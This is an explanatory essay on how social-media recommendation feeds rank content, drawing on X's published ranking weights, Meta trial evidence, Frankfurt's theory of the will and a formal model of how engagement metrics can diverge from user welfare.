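# Platform goals and users' own goals: how recommendation feeds direct attention

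## What is the gap between a platform's goals and a person's own?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a pool too large to browse. YouTube uses one for videos, and Spotify uses one for songs. On social media, the output is usually a feed, a continuous sequence of items shown to one person. Two people who open Instagram at the same moment see different feeds because the software chooses items for each of them based partly on what they did on earlier visits. The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement, and it includes clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits. Companies use engagement to tune the software and to judge whether a new version of a product is better than the old one.

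Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.64 billion people using its apps on an average day in September 2026, 3% more than a year before. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that the total also covers Messenger and WhatsApp, so it includes people who only sent a message and never looked at a feed.

Most of these people pay Meta nothing. Advertisers supplied almost all of the company's $64.6 billion in revenue for the quarter, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). That is just under $18 for each daily user. The number of ads shown rose by 10%, faster than the number of users, but it isn't clear from the figures whether people stayed longer or saw more ads per minute. Meta itself links the feed to its revenue. In TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (2026), the company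 credits its AI investments with "substantial incremental advertising revenue" and points to stronger engagement and more targeted recommendations.

When critics talk about a platform's goals, they mean the metrics that managers ask their staff to raise and that staff design the software to raise. The dispute is over whether raising those metrics also helps users do what they want with their lives.

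### Rabbits and lettuce

The idea that attention is a resource worth competing for is older than the web. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, compared information to his neighbours' two pet rabbits, which bred until there was not enough lettuce. He argued that information uses up attention in the same way, so a wealth of it "creates a poverty of attention" and someone has to decide how to allocate what little there is.

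Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015), a blog post that reprints long extracts from Simon's essay, includes a less famous passage in which he says that the reader bears most of the cost of information. Simon used to suggest that his friends work out what the *New York Times* really cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions, and Simon allowed that the benefits perhaps still outweighed the costs.

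Herbert Simon argued that a system meant to help people must absorb more information than it puts out. He thought a manager's information system should reduce the time the manager spends receiving information. A recommender system partly meets this standard, because it sifts millions of videos that nobody could sift by hand. But if the company tunes it to lengthen visits, users spend all the time they saved on searching, and more, on watching.

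### The faulty GPS

James Williams spent more than ten years at Google before he took a doctorate in technology ethics at Oxford. In *Distraction by Design*, the opening part of a book on the attention economy, Williams (2018) recalls a moment when he had more technology in his life than ever and found it harder than ever to do what he wanted to do. He began to look differently at the dashboards around him, which tracked views, time on site, clicks and total conversions (the purchases or sign-ups that follow an ad). He contrasts these measures with people's own goals, such as learning the piano, spending more time with their families or planning a trip they have been putting off. He adds that nobody starts the day hoping to spend as many hours as possible on social media.

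Williams compares the mismatch to a car GPS that misdirects its driver. On the first trip it finds the right address. On the second it stops several streets away, and on the third it ends up miles off, on the wrong side of town. When the driver gives up and enters a home address, the route leads to a different city. Any reasonable person would return the GPS, but Williams argues that people accept the same misdirection from the technologies that guide them through information.

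The comparison fails in one respect. A driver enters a destination, so anyone can tell when the device has missed it, but people don't enter goals such as "learn the piano" into a feed. The software has to rely mostly on past behaviour, and the user may not have a goal in mind at all. Critics therefore need another way to establish that a feed has misdirected someone.

A platform and its users can have different goals without those goals conflicting. A baker wants to sell more loaves, and customers don't share that goal, but both gain from the trade. In his doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, Williams (2017) holds that these technologies push people toward goals that "may or may not align with our own". His book, published a year later, asserts a deep misalignment. To support this stronger claim, he needs evidence that time on site keeps people from pursuing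 their own goals, such as learning the piano, and for that the book's opening chapters rely heavily on his own experience.

### Spotlight, starlight, daylight

*Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), the book that includes *Distraction by Design*, offers a way to sort the possible harms. In it, Williams broadens "attention" to cover everything a person uses to navigate life, and divides it into three "lights".

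Williams uses "spotlight" to mean attention to the task at hand. For example, someone goes to put the kettle on, gets a notification from a game, and never makes the tea. Williams cites a finding that people take 23 minutes on average to regain focus after an interruption, but he considers any single lapse minor, like eating one potato chip.

He uses "starlight" to mean the ability to steer by longer-term goals and values. He gives himself as an example. Social media had trained him to chase likes, and he spent more and more time thinking up clever posts to get them, rather than because he had anything to say. He calls this pettiness, which means treating a low-level goal as though it mattered in its own right. Over months, the habit can lead a person to live in a way that conflicts with their values.

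Williams uses "daylight" to mean the capacities that let people set goals in the first place, including reflection, memory and reasoning. A phone can fill the small gaps in a day when its owner might otherwise have thought about priorities. Williams cites an average of 150 phone checks a day and thinks they displace a lot of reflection. But the figure only measures how often people check their phones, and nobody knows how many of those moments they would otherwise have spent reflecting.

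Williams writes that his scheme is exploratory and makes no scientific claim. It does show why the charge against the platforms is hard to test. People can usually tell when they have lost an afternoon or drifted from a long-held ambition, and a researcher can ask them about it, but someone whose capacity to reflect has worn down may report that everything is fine. Williams considers this third harm the gravest, and it is also the one that a user's reported satisfaction does least to rule out.

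### Wanting to want

The three lights roughly follow a theory of the will that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1971. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will*, introduces it with the example of a chocolate chip cookie. If I want the cookie and eat it, I have acted freely. But if I wish I did not want it, a different kind of freedom is at stake, which is freedom over what desires I have.

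Course notes from Pomona College give Frankfurt's definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and the one that actually moves a person to act is that person's will. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind, the desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand his patients, without ever wanting it to lead him to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives wanting to want to concentrate on one's work as an everyday example of a second-order volition.

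Frankfurt uses three drug addicts as examples. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wishes he didn't, and takes it anyway, against his will in Frankfurt's sense. The "wanton" addict has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, though he would take the drug even if he weren't.

Three people might be scrolling through videos at one in the morning. One wishes he were less drawn to the next video but keeps watching. Another has never asked himself whether he minds. The third has thought about it and likes to end the day this way. Their watch time may be the same, and a company that looks only at engagement would conclude that all three are equally satisfied.

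A reflective preference is what a person endorses after considering their own goals. It can differ from their behaviour. It can also differ from their stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked, because people can answer a survey quickly without considering their goals. The idea takes its structure from Frankfurt, with the added requirement that the person has stopped to think.

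Philosophers have questioned the theory on several points, and some of their questions also apply to feeds. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether second-order desires are always what someone really wants. A man brought up to think idleness shameful may wish he did not enjoy silly videos, and he might be freer if he simply enjoyed them. The notes also raise the questions of why anyone should stop at the second order and whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree. The last question matters here because a feed could in principle close the gap by leading its users to approve of scrolling, and few people would call that a success.

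### Where a gap could come from

If there is a gap, it could have at least three sources. Critics of the platforms often conflate them, but each can exist without the others.

One cause of the gap is how the company earns its money. In Sifted's *We must stop tech platforms from distracting us by design* (2019), Williams says that platforms sell ads, and the longer people look at the screen, the more ads there are to sell. He calls the problem structural and declines to blame anyone in particular. He also thinks a government that controls the media, as in China, can have interests just as far from the public's. Better data would not solve the problem, because a company that knew exactly how much good each hour did each viewer would still earn money from the useless hours. It does have some reason to care about those hours, since people who feel cheated may leave, but how much reason depends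 on how many do.

Another possible source of the gap is bad measurement. A company may sincerely want to benefit its users but be unable to observe the benefit, so it tries to increase a measurable proxy instead, usually watch time. Companies that don't depend on advertising can also focus on users' time. Reed Hastings named Snapchat, YouTube and sleep among Netflix's competitors when he was its chief executive and its revenue came from subscriptions. Facebook's "like" button is a less clear example. According to Williams, its creator meant it to send "little bits of positivity", but it soon came to serve advertisers' demand for data and engagement. As a remedy, Williams urges people in his thesis to make sure that "we measure everything we value".

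The remaining source of the gap is the user. Williams's best example involves no platform, ads or tracking of time on site. In his last year of high school in Texas, he bought a graphing calculator, loaded a copy of Tetris that a classmate had found, and played it when calculus got dull. Soon he was opening the game without deciding to. He was ashamed of this, which made the game's quick rewards even more tempting, and he eventually failed a test and lost his place in a journalism competition. He says no one else was to blame.

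The sources of the gap can reinforce one another. Williams argues that once advertising became the default way to pay for digital services, designers began judging the services by advertising's measures. A team that tests one design after another and keeps whatever adds minutes may end up exploiting the kind of weakness Williams had at about seventeen, even if no one on the team intended to. Distinguishing the sources still matters, because a remedy for one might not fix another. Replacing ads with subscriptions changes how a company earns money, but not its metrics if it goes on counting hours. Asking users whether their time was well spent improves the measurement, though a company may still have reason to ignore the answers. Neither step would have helped the teenage Williams with his calculator.

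### The case for the platforms

In the platforms' defence, people choose to open these apps many times a day, and they have reasons to, such as friends and news. Williams grants much of this. He writes that his phone lets him chat with his family in Seattle, read any Shakespeare play or send a message to his elected representative. Time with family was on his own list of human goals, and for a family separated by an ocean, the app may be how they get it. An economist would add that choices reveal preferences, as when Simon's friends did the calculation and kept taking the newspaper. The platforms' defence relies heavily on that assumption.

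Williams lists projects and plans as goals, but someone who has worked all day may only want to rest. He partly anticipates this by separating leisure from entertainment. Leisure in his sense is unstructured time in which the mind wanders, and an endless feed crowds it out. Many people would disagree about their own evenings, and if the standard is what they endorse on reflection, their judgment counts for more than his theory of leisure. His favourite evidence is also awkward for him here, because he holds that the perspective of the dying is the one that is truly ours, and the first regret he reports is having worked too hard.

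This defence applies to someone who likes to end the day with videos, but it is much weaker for someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and is still watching at one in the morning, wishing she could stop. Both kinds of use exist, and daily user counts don't measure how common each one is.

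## How does a feed choose what to show next?

Software assembles a feed right after a user opens the app. It gathers candidate items, predicts what the user would do with each one, combines the predictions into a ranking score, removes items that break a rule and shows the rest. It then records how the user reacts, and engineers use the record to retrain the model that makes the predictions. Most large platforms work roughly this way, though they keep the details private.

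X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Social Media Today reports that X first posted the code in 2023 and promised to keep it current, but never did. Researchers told Engadget that the January 2026 release was of little use for understanding how the platform works. The August 2026 release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the numbers that set how much each signal counts, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post might break the rules.

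### From millions of posts to thirty-five

A platform can't run its best model on every post for every user, because the feed has to appear almost at once. Zou and Sun (2025) explain in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* that companies therefore split the job into stages. A fast method narrows the available posts to a manageable pool, and slower, more accurate models then rank that pool.

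X draws candidate posts from two main sources. A system called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a model called Phoenix searches for posts by everyone else. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August code with the help of AI, Phoenix turns the viewer and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts that look like a promising match. The viewer's numbers combine a lasting description of that person with their recent activity, so someone who starts liking piano videos should soon have more of them among the candidates. The result is a few thousand posts, and later steps can't recover any that this step missed.

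*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article on the same release, lists the posts X removes before ranking: duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. Phoenix then makes its predictions for the remaining posts, and X selects the 50 with the best scores. It shows 35 and keeps the other 15 as spares, because checks after the ranking may remove some posts. These checks are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts by people the user follows, because a spam detector that catches nearly all spam also catches some legitimate posts, and X accepts that error only for strangers.

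X's software handles advertising last, after ranking the posts. It sorts them into those that are safe to show beside an ad and those that aren't, and it may change their order so that each ad appears next to safe ones.

The user's response to what the feed shows then becomes data for choosing what to show next. Facebook infers interests from likes, comments, viewing and "thousands of other signals", according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). This data is biased because it records how people reacted to what earlier versions of the feed showed them, and contains very little about how they would have reacted to everything else.

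### The ranking score

Phoenix does not predict whether a post is good, or even whether it is relevant. It predicts dozens of separate actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or reporting the post. X then combines the predictions with a formula that other platforms also use in some version:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

An example with invented numbers shows how much a feed's choice depends on the weights. Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15. Post A is a pleasant photograph that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. Post B is a provocative opinion that the same user has a 4% chance of liking and a 3% chance of replying to.

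| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 15 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The photograph ranks first when the weights are equal, but the less liked post scores much higher with the higher reply weight. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.4, even if the user, the posts and the quality of the predictions stay the same.

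The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights. A feed could therefore predict everyone's behaviour perfectly and still serve them badly if the company gives weight to the wrong things.

X has kept changing its weights since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick describes a release from about the start of December 2026. Mick is an outsider who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

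His reading is unofficial, and X has not confirmed it. The table sets his figures beside those that Antipov gives for August.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 (Antipov) | Weight in the later release (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Sending by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
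| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight wouldn't change the order of posts. The penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79 because the weight of a like rose faster than the penalty did, although Mick presents the change as a tougher penalty.

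The August weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report a post, not the number of reports it has already received. When the weights came out, many people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov relays X's explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For a typical post, then, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

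Negative signals can still determine the order. In August a reply had a weight of 5, so the photograph (post A) would have scored 0.075 and the provocative post (post B) 0.17. The photograph would have moved back ahead if the chance of a "not interested" tap on the provocative post had been higher by about 1 in 450.

A post also scores higher the longer the model expects the user to spend on it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds a weight of 0.004 for each expected second. The weight for a copied link is far larger, at 20, but most posts have only a small chance of getting even a like. In August, a 5% chance of a like added 0.025 to a post's score, about the same as six seconds of expected viewing. According to the blog, this is raw arithmetic, and the model may scale its predictions in ways that change the effect.

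X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also marks down repeated posts by one author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. It may lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to find out whether people like it. It also spreads out similar posts. These steps give up some predicted engagement in the short run but may increase engagement later, since people get bored with a feed full of one author.

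### What platforms have counted

Companies have often changed what their feeds count because the previous choice caused problems. YouTube's recommendations used to favour videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Viewers who fall for a misleading title usually leave within seconds, so the change made such titles less profitable. It also favoured long videos over short ones that answered the same question.

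In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mostly among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The new ranking score gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. Some Facebook staff warned that these weights rewarded outrage, since an infuriating post can draw many comments, according to internal documents that a former employee disclosed in 2021.

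CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reproduces a reading of Twitter's 2023 code by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who saw a strong resemblance to Facebook's weights. A retweet was worth 2 likes, a reply was worth 54, and a reply that the author answered was worth 150. By August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth 10 likes, although X had added a bonus that raised this to 40 for original posts by people who the user follows and who follow the user back.

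When the ranking gives an action a heavy weight, people have an incentive to write posts that ask for that action. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that, according to X's description of the labels, the ranking ignores predicted replies to those posts. He could not confirm that this rule is in force, because the setting that turns it on is not in the public code.

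X has since put more emphasis on how long people spend on posts. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced a model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that looks for posts people will read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have, and notes that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

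### Tests that choose the design

Most large platforms use A/B tests to choose the formula for the ranking score that selects posts. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares a metric between the groups. For example, one group might get a reply weight of 15 and another a reply weight of 10. If the second group spends more time in the app or comes back on more days, the platform releases that group's version to everyone.

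Zou and Sun treat testing on live users as a necessary part of building a real recommender. They collected papers from 2020 to 2024 with at least one author from industry and kept only the 272 that had tested their method this way. They note that at industry scale even a 1% gain can bring in substantial money.

Small gains also compound. If a team ships twenty changes and each adds 1% to time spent, the total increase is about 22%. No single change has to look manipulative, and nobody has to know why it worked. A change might raise average time spent by showing people better videos or by making the exit harder to notice, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two. A/B testing therefore acts as a second optimiser, one that works on the whole product and can produce a design that no one intended.

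Average time on an app can also rise when most users spend less time there. If a change leads the heaviest tenth of users to stay twelve minutes longer a day and everyone else to stay one minute less, the average rises by 0.3 minutes and the change passes, though nine users in ten responded by using the app less.

A company can guard against some of this by watching several metrics at once and by withholding a change from a small group for months to see whether the gain lasts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's code can hold back a fixed share of recommendations in this way, but that the share is set to zero by default. A team that wants to release a change this month has a reason to prefer the result of a two-week test.

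### Autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and unpredictable rewards

A/B tests also shape the features around the ranking. Autoplay starts another video when the last one ends, so viewers have to decide to stop rather than decide to go on. People who are tired or absorbed often don't make that decision and keep watching by default, and the platform may record watch time even for someone who has fallen asleep.

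Endless scrolling loads new posts before the user reaches the end of the feed, so the feed has no breaks. A newspaper has a last page, and older websites had a link at the bottom that readers had to click for more. These breaks gave people a moment to notice the time. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the lawyers who sued Meta in Los Angeles in 2026 named the infinite feed among the features they say the company designed to hook people.

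Notifications reach people who have already left the feed. Many are useful, such as an alert about a message from a sister. Others announce that an acquaintance has posted for the first time in a while, mainly to prompt a visit. The platform can test the wording and timing of notifications as it tests the ranking, and keep whatever brings the most people back.

The argument about unpredictable rewards comes from animal psychology. B. F. Skinner and his colleagues found that pigeons peck quickly and steadily when food arrives after a varying number of pecks, and that they keep pecking long after the food stops. Critics compare this to pulling down on a feed to refresh it, which only occasionally brings up something delightful. They often add that slot machines work on the same principle.

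Comparing a feed to a slot machine is only partly fair. The maker of a slot machine sets the odds on purpose. A feed is unpredictable mostly because friends post irregularly and the software often guesses wrong, and a company would presumably make every item enjoyable if it could. Users may respond to the uncertainty in the same way whether or not it is intended. But a feed's similarity to the feeding schedules in pigeon experiments doesn't show how many minutes of scrolling the uncertainty causes.

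### Why a minute is worth money

A platform's advertising revenue is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each one spends, times the ads shown per minute, times the price of an ad. More ads per minute annoy people, and Meta already has a large share of the world's internet users, so increasing time or price is an attractive way to grow revenue. Zou and Sun note that extra time can also help sell memberships.

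Meta's quarterly revenue is $64.6 billion, so 1% more time from users would be worth up to about $650 million a quarter if the number of ads grew with it and ad prices held. But prices might fall, because people who are half asleep may buy little during the extra minutes, and advertisers who notice will pay less. Engagement does help raise prices, though, because the company learns a little more from every click about what the user might buy.

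Some users' minutes are also worth more to a platform than others'. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, since most have little money to spend and are less attractive to advertisers. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways* that critics think Meta wants teenagers because they may stay for decades. The plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury an internal document consistent with that view. According to the document, the company had to bring teenagers in as tweens if it wanted to "win big with teens."

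### Targets in the companies' own files

That trial produced the most detailed public evidence so far of the goals of managers at a large platform. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, says Instagram and YouTube addicted her as a child, which both companies deny. In February 2026, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Zuckerberg about an earlier statement to Congress that Instagram's employees had no goals to increase the time people spend on the app.

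Lanier produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising users' time by 12% over the next year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Lanier also went through documents with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

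Zuckerberg replied that the company used to have time goals and deliberately dropped them in favour of "utility and value". The documents' dates give him some support. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that most of the documents that focused on time spent came from 2017 or 2018.

A later document, from 2022, listed "milestones" for Instagram in which average daily use would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that these were goals and called them figures the company would expect to see if it did good work. He told the court he was not trying to maximise time spent in any given month, according to Quartz. The distinction matters because employees don't earn bonuses for meeting a forecast. But managers will still want to know why if use falls behind the forecast growth of nearly 5% a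 year.

Another document is harder to explain as a forecast. In it, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that the company's short videos, Reels, had "driven time to all-time highs" and that his stretch goal was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg answered that time was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against its competitors. Together, the documents show that time targets were explicit in the mid-2010s and that senior managers still measured themselves by time after the company said it had dropped such targets. They don't show how much weight time had in the ranking score.

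Outside court, executives have spoken more openly about the time people spend on their platforms. On earnings calls in 2025, Meta credited better recommendations with increases in the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2026 it again told investors about stronger engagement. When Musk announced X's new models, he said that "user active seconds" were reaching new highs almost every day and posted a chart. IBTimes UK cautions that no one has independently verified the figures.

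### What the companies say in reply

The companies answer that people spend time on their apps because they find them valuable. Zuckerberg told the jury that if something is valuable, people will use it more. At a separate trial in New Mexico, he said that Meta tries to make its apps useful, not to increase the time people spend on them, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. Mosseri testified that decisions that are profitable but harm people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run.

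Companies also ask people directly. YouTube says it surveys viewers about videos they have watched, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in its ranking. X sometimes places a survey in the twelfth slot of its feed. Meta lets Facebook users type what they want to see more or less of, and says recommendations respond within the same session.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this counts. YouTube has not published how much weight it gives a predicted survey answer relative to a predicted minute of watch time. In its announcement, Meta does not explain how its software weighs a typed request against those thousands of other signals. X has published far more, but the weights that Antipov and Mick list are all for things people do on the site, not for survey answers.

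The "not interested" button comes closest to a stated preference with a known weight, and X weights it heavily. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* supports the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because it let users improve their feeds by signaling what they didn't want, but argues that clearer controls would have been better. The button works only for people who use it, and someone may watch a video to the end and regret it without tapping anything.

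Long-term retention, meaning whether people still use the product months later, is a better measure than this week's clicks. It would expose a feed full of misleading titles, because people eventually tire of being fooled and leave. It is much less likely to expose a feed that people wish they could stop using, because they keep using it anyway.

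## Do clicks show what people want?

Zuckerberg's defence in court was that people use what they find valuable. Economics has a more careful version of this idea, called revealed preference, which assumes that what people choose shows what they want. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, an economist infers that she prefers apples, without needing to ask her why.

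Treating behaviour as a sign of what people want suits a feed well. People leave a record of their behaviour just by using an app, whereas few of them ever answer a survey about it. Behaviour is also harder to fake than a survey answer when it takes time, as watching an hour-long documentary does. Time spent is therefore better evidence than a like, which takes almost no effort. Behaviour can also reveal tastes that people would never think to mention. For example, someone who has watched forty videos about restoring old tools probably didn't know beforehand that they wanted to see any.

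A company that goes by people's choices also doesn't have to decide what is good for them. An engineer may think piano lessons are a better use of an evening than football highlights, but a football fan has no reason to accept that judgment. Critics have also sometimes been too quick to blame software for what people watch. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point to studies which found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links on other websites. Before these studies, many supposed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

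All of this works only if people choose in line with their own wishes. If they often don't, even a well-meaning company that studies their choices will misread what they want.

### A platform that means well

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of how a company can misread what its users want. The company in their model cares only about its users' welfare, but it can't observe welfare, so it goes by how long people stay. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

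Their user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay, looking ahead and allowing for the items that the impulsive self will make it sit through. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app.

Four quantities describe the situation:

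- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested, so it sets how long interest lasts.
- p is moreishness, the probability that an item makes the user take the next one without deliberating.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user is still interested. The chance of losing interest after any one item is 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Each item brings v and costs W. In the second phase the user has had enough but can't necessarily leave. The chance of going on to one more item is p, the chance of going on to a second is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) items. These items bring the deliberate self nothing, and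 each still costs W. Putting the phases together gives two formulas:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away, and both figures are zero.

The value of an item, v, appears only in the second formula. If a company made every video twice as valuable to people who already visit, their sessions would stay the same length unless the videos also held their interest for longer.

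### Five items or fifteen

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, interest lasts five items on average, and each is worth 2 more than the alternative. The table shows what happens if the company then raises moreishness and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Items after interest has ended | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
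| 10/11 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company can see only the second column. In each A/B test, the new version looks better than the last, and sessions triple in length while the user's gain falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. If a company can change only moreishness, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit "cold turkey".

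Better content can produce the same session lengths. Suppose a second team leaves p at zero and finds videos that hold people's interest for longer. Raising q from 0.8 to 5/6 also lengthens the session from five items to six, but the user's gain rises to 12. Raising q to 14/15 gives sessions of 15 items and a gain of 30. A manager who compared the two teams by session length would rate them equally.

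Moreishness isn't always bad. A joke in a physics lecture may keep the impulsive self watching and also improve the lecture. Suppose that value in the example rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. The best point for the user is then p = 0.5, where the session is still six items long but the user gains 11, compared with 10 from content with no moreishness. A company that judges by session length will keep raising p to about 0.93, where sessions last nearly 19 items and the user's gain is again zero.

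Session length can mislead even when viewers have no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. If padding raises the number of items a viewer needs from five to ten (q = 0.9) but cuts the value of each to 1.8, the viewer watches twice as much but gains 8 instead of 10.

But under the same theory, engagement is a fair proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the average value of an item stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible feed would hold the user for five items. A company that maximises session length then leaves that user worse off by at most about 1.2, out of a possible 10 or so. Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of content salad, since a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl does little harm.

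A company may also notice the damage because people differ in what else they could be doing. Suppose the original example has a second user with better things to do, so that W = 1.5 for that user. At p = 0.5, both users visit and each watches six items. At p = 0.9, the first watches fourteen and the second quits. Total viewing rises from 12 items to 14 and viewing per visitor more than doubles, but half the visitors are gone. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest counting how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay. These counts would reveal the damage only through people who have something better to do, since those with the worst alternatives stay the longest.

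### What the model leaves out

The model treats items as independent, so one video can't make the next more tempting, and the feed doesn't adapt during a visit. Users in the model don't form habits, and a month of scrolling doesn't change p. Economists' models of addiction, by contrast, allow past consumption to change how much a person enjoys the next dose and how bad it feels to go without. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge their model's limits and leave them for later work.

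For the user to quit when p passes 10/11, she also has to estimate correctly what a visit is worth. Someone who opens an app every night for "just ten minutes" and underestimates p every time could keep visiting even though the visits leave her worse off, and the company would never see the sudden drop.

Kleinberg and colleagues' largest assumption is that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so they count an item that delights only the impulsive self as a pure loss. Someone might object to this in the case of the man from the Pomona notes, whose upbringing taught him to think idleness shameful. If each of his "unwanted" videos gave him pleasure worth 1, and that pleasure counted, his gain in the example would stay at 10 however moreish the feed became.

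The model shows that engagement can rise while welfare falls, and it shows what to look for, but it doesn't give a value of p for Instagram or TikTok. To find out whether real feeds have this problem, researchers need other evidence of what users want, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them.

### Twenty tweets each

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied this question with 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while hiding the tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, about 20 in total, in random order. One question was whether they wanted Twitter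 to show them tweets like the one they were viewing.

The chronological tweets are a baseline that reflects each person's own decisions about whom to follow. If the ranking serves people's wishes better than those decisions alone, people should want the tweets it selects more than the chronological ones.

They did, but only slightly. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed typically vary.

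| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which makes the ranking a clear improvement by the standard of revealed preference. But users themselves reported only a very slight improvement overall, and for politics they found the ranked feed worse than the latest tweets.

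The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected that a company that tests its ranking for whether people come back would make readers happier and less angry. Readers of the ranked tweets did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

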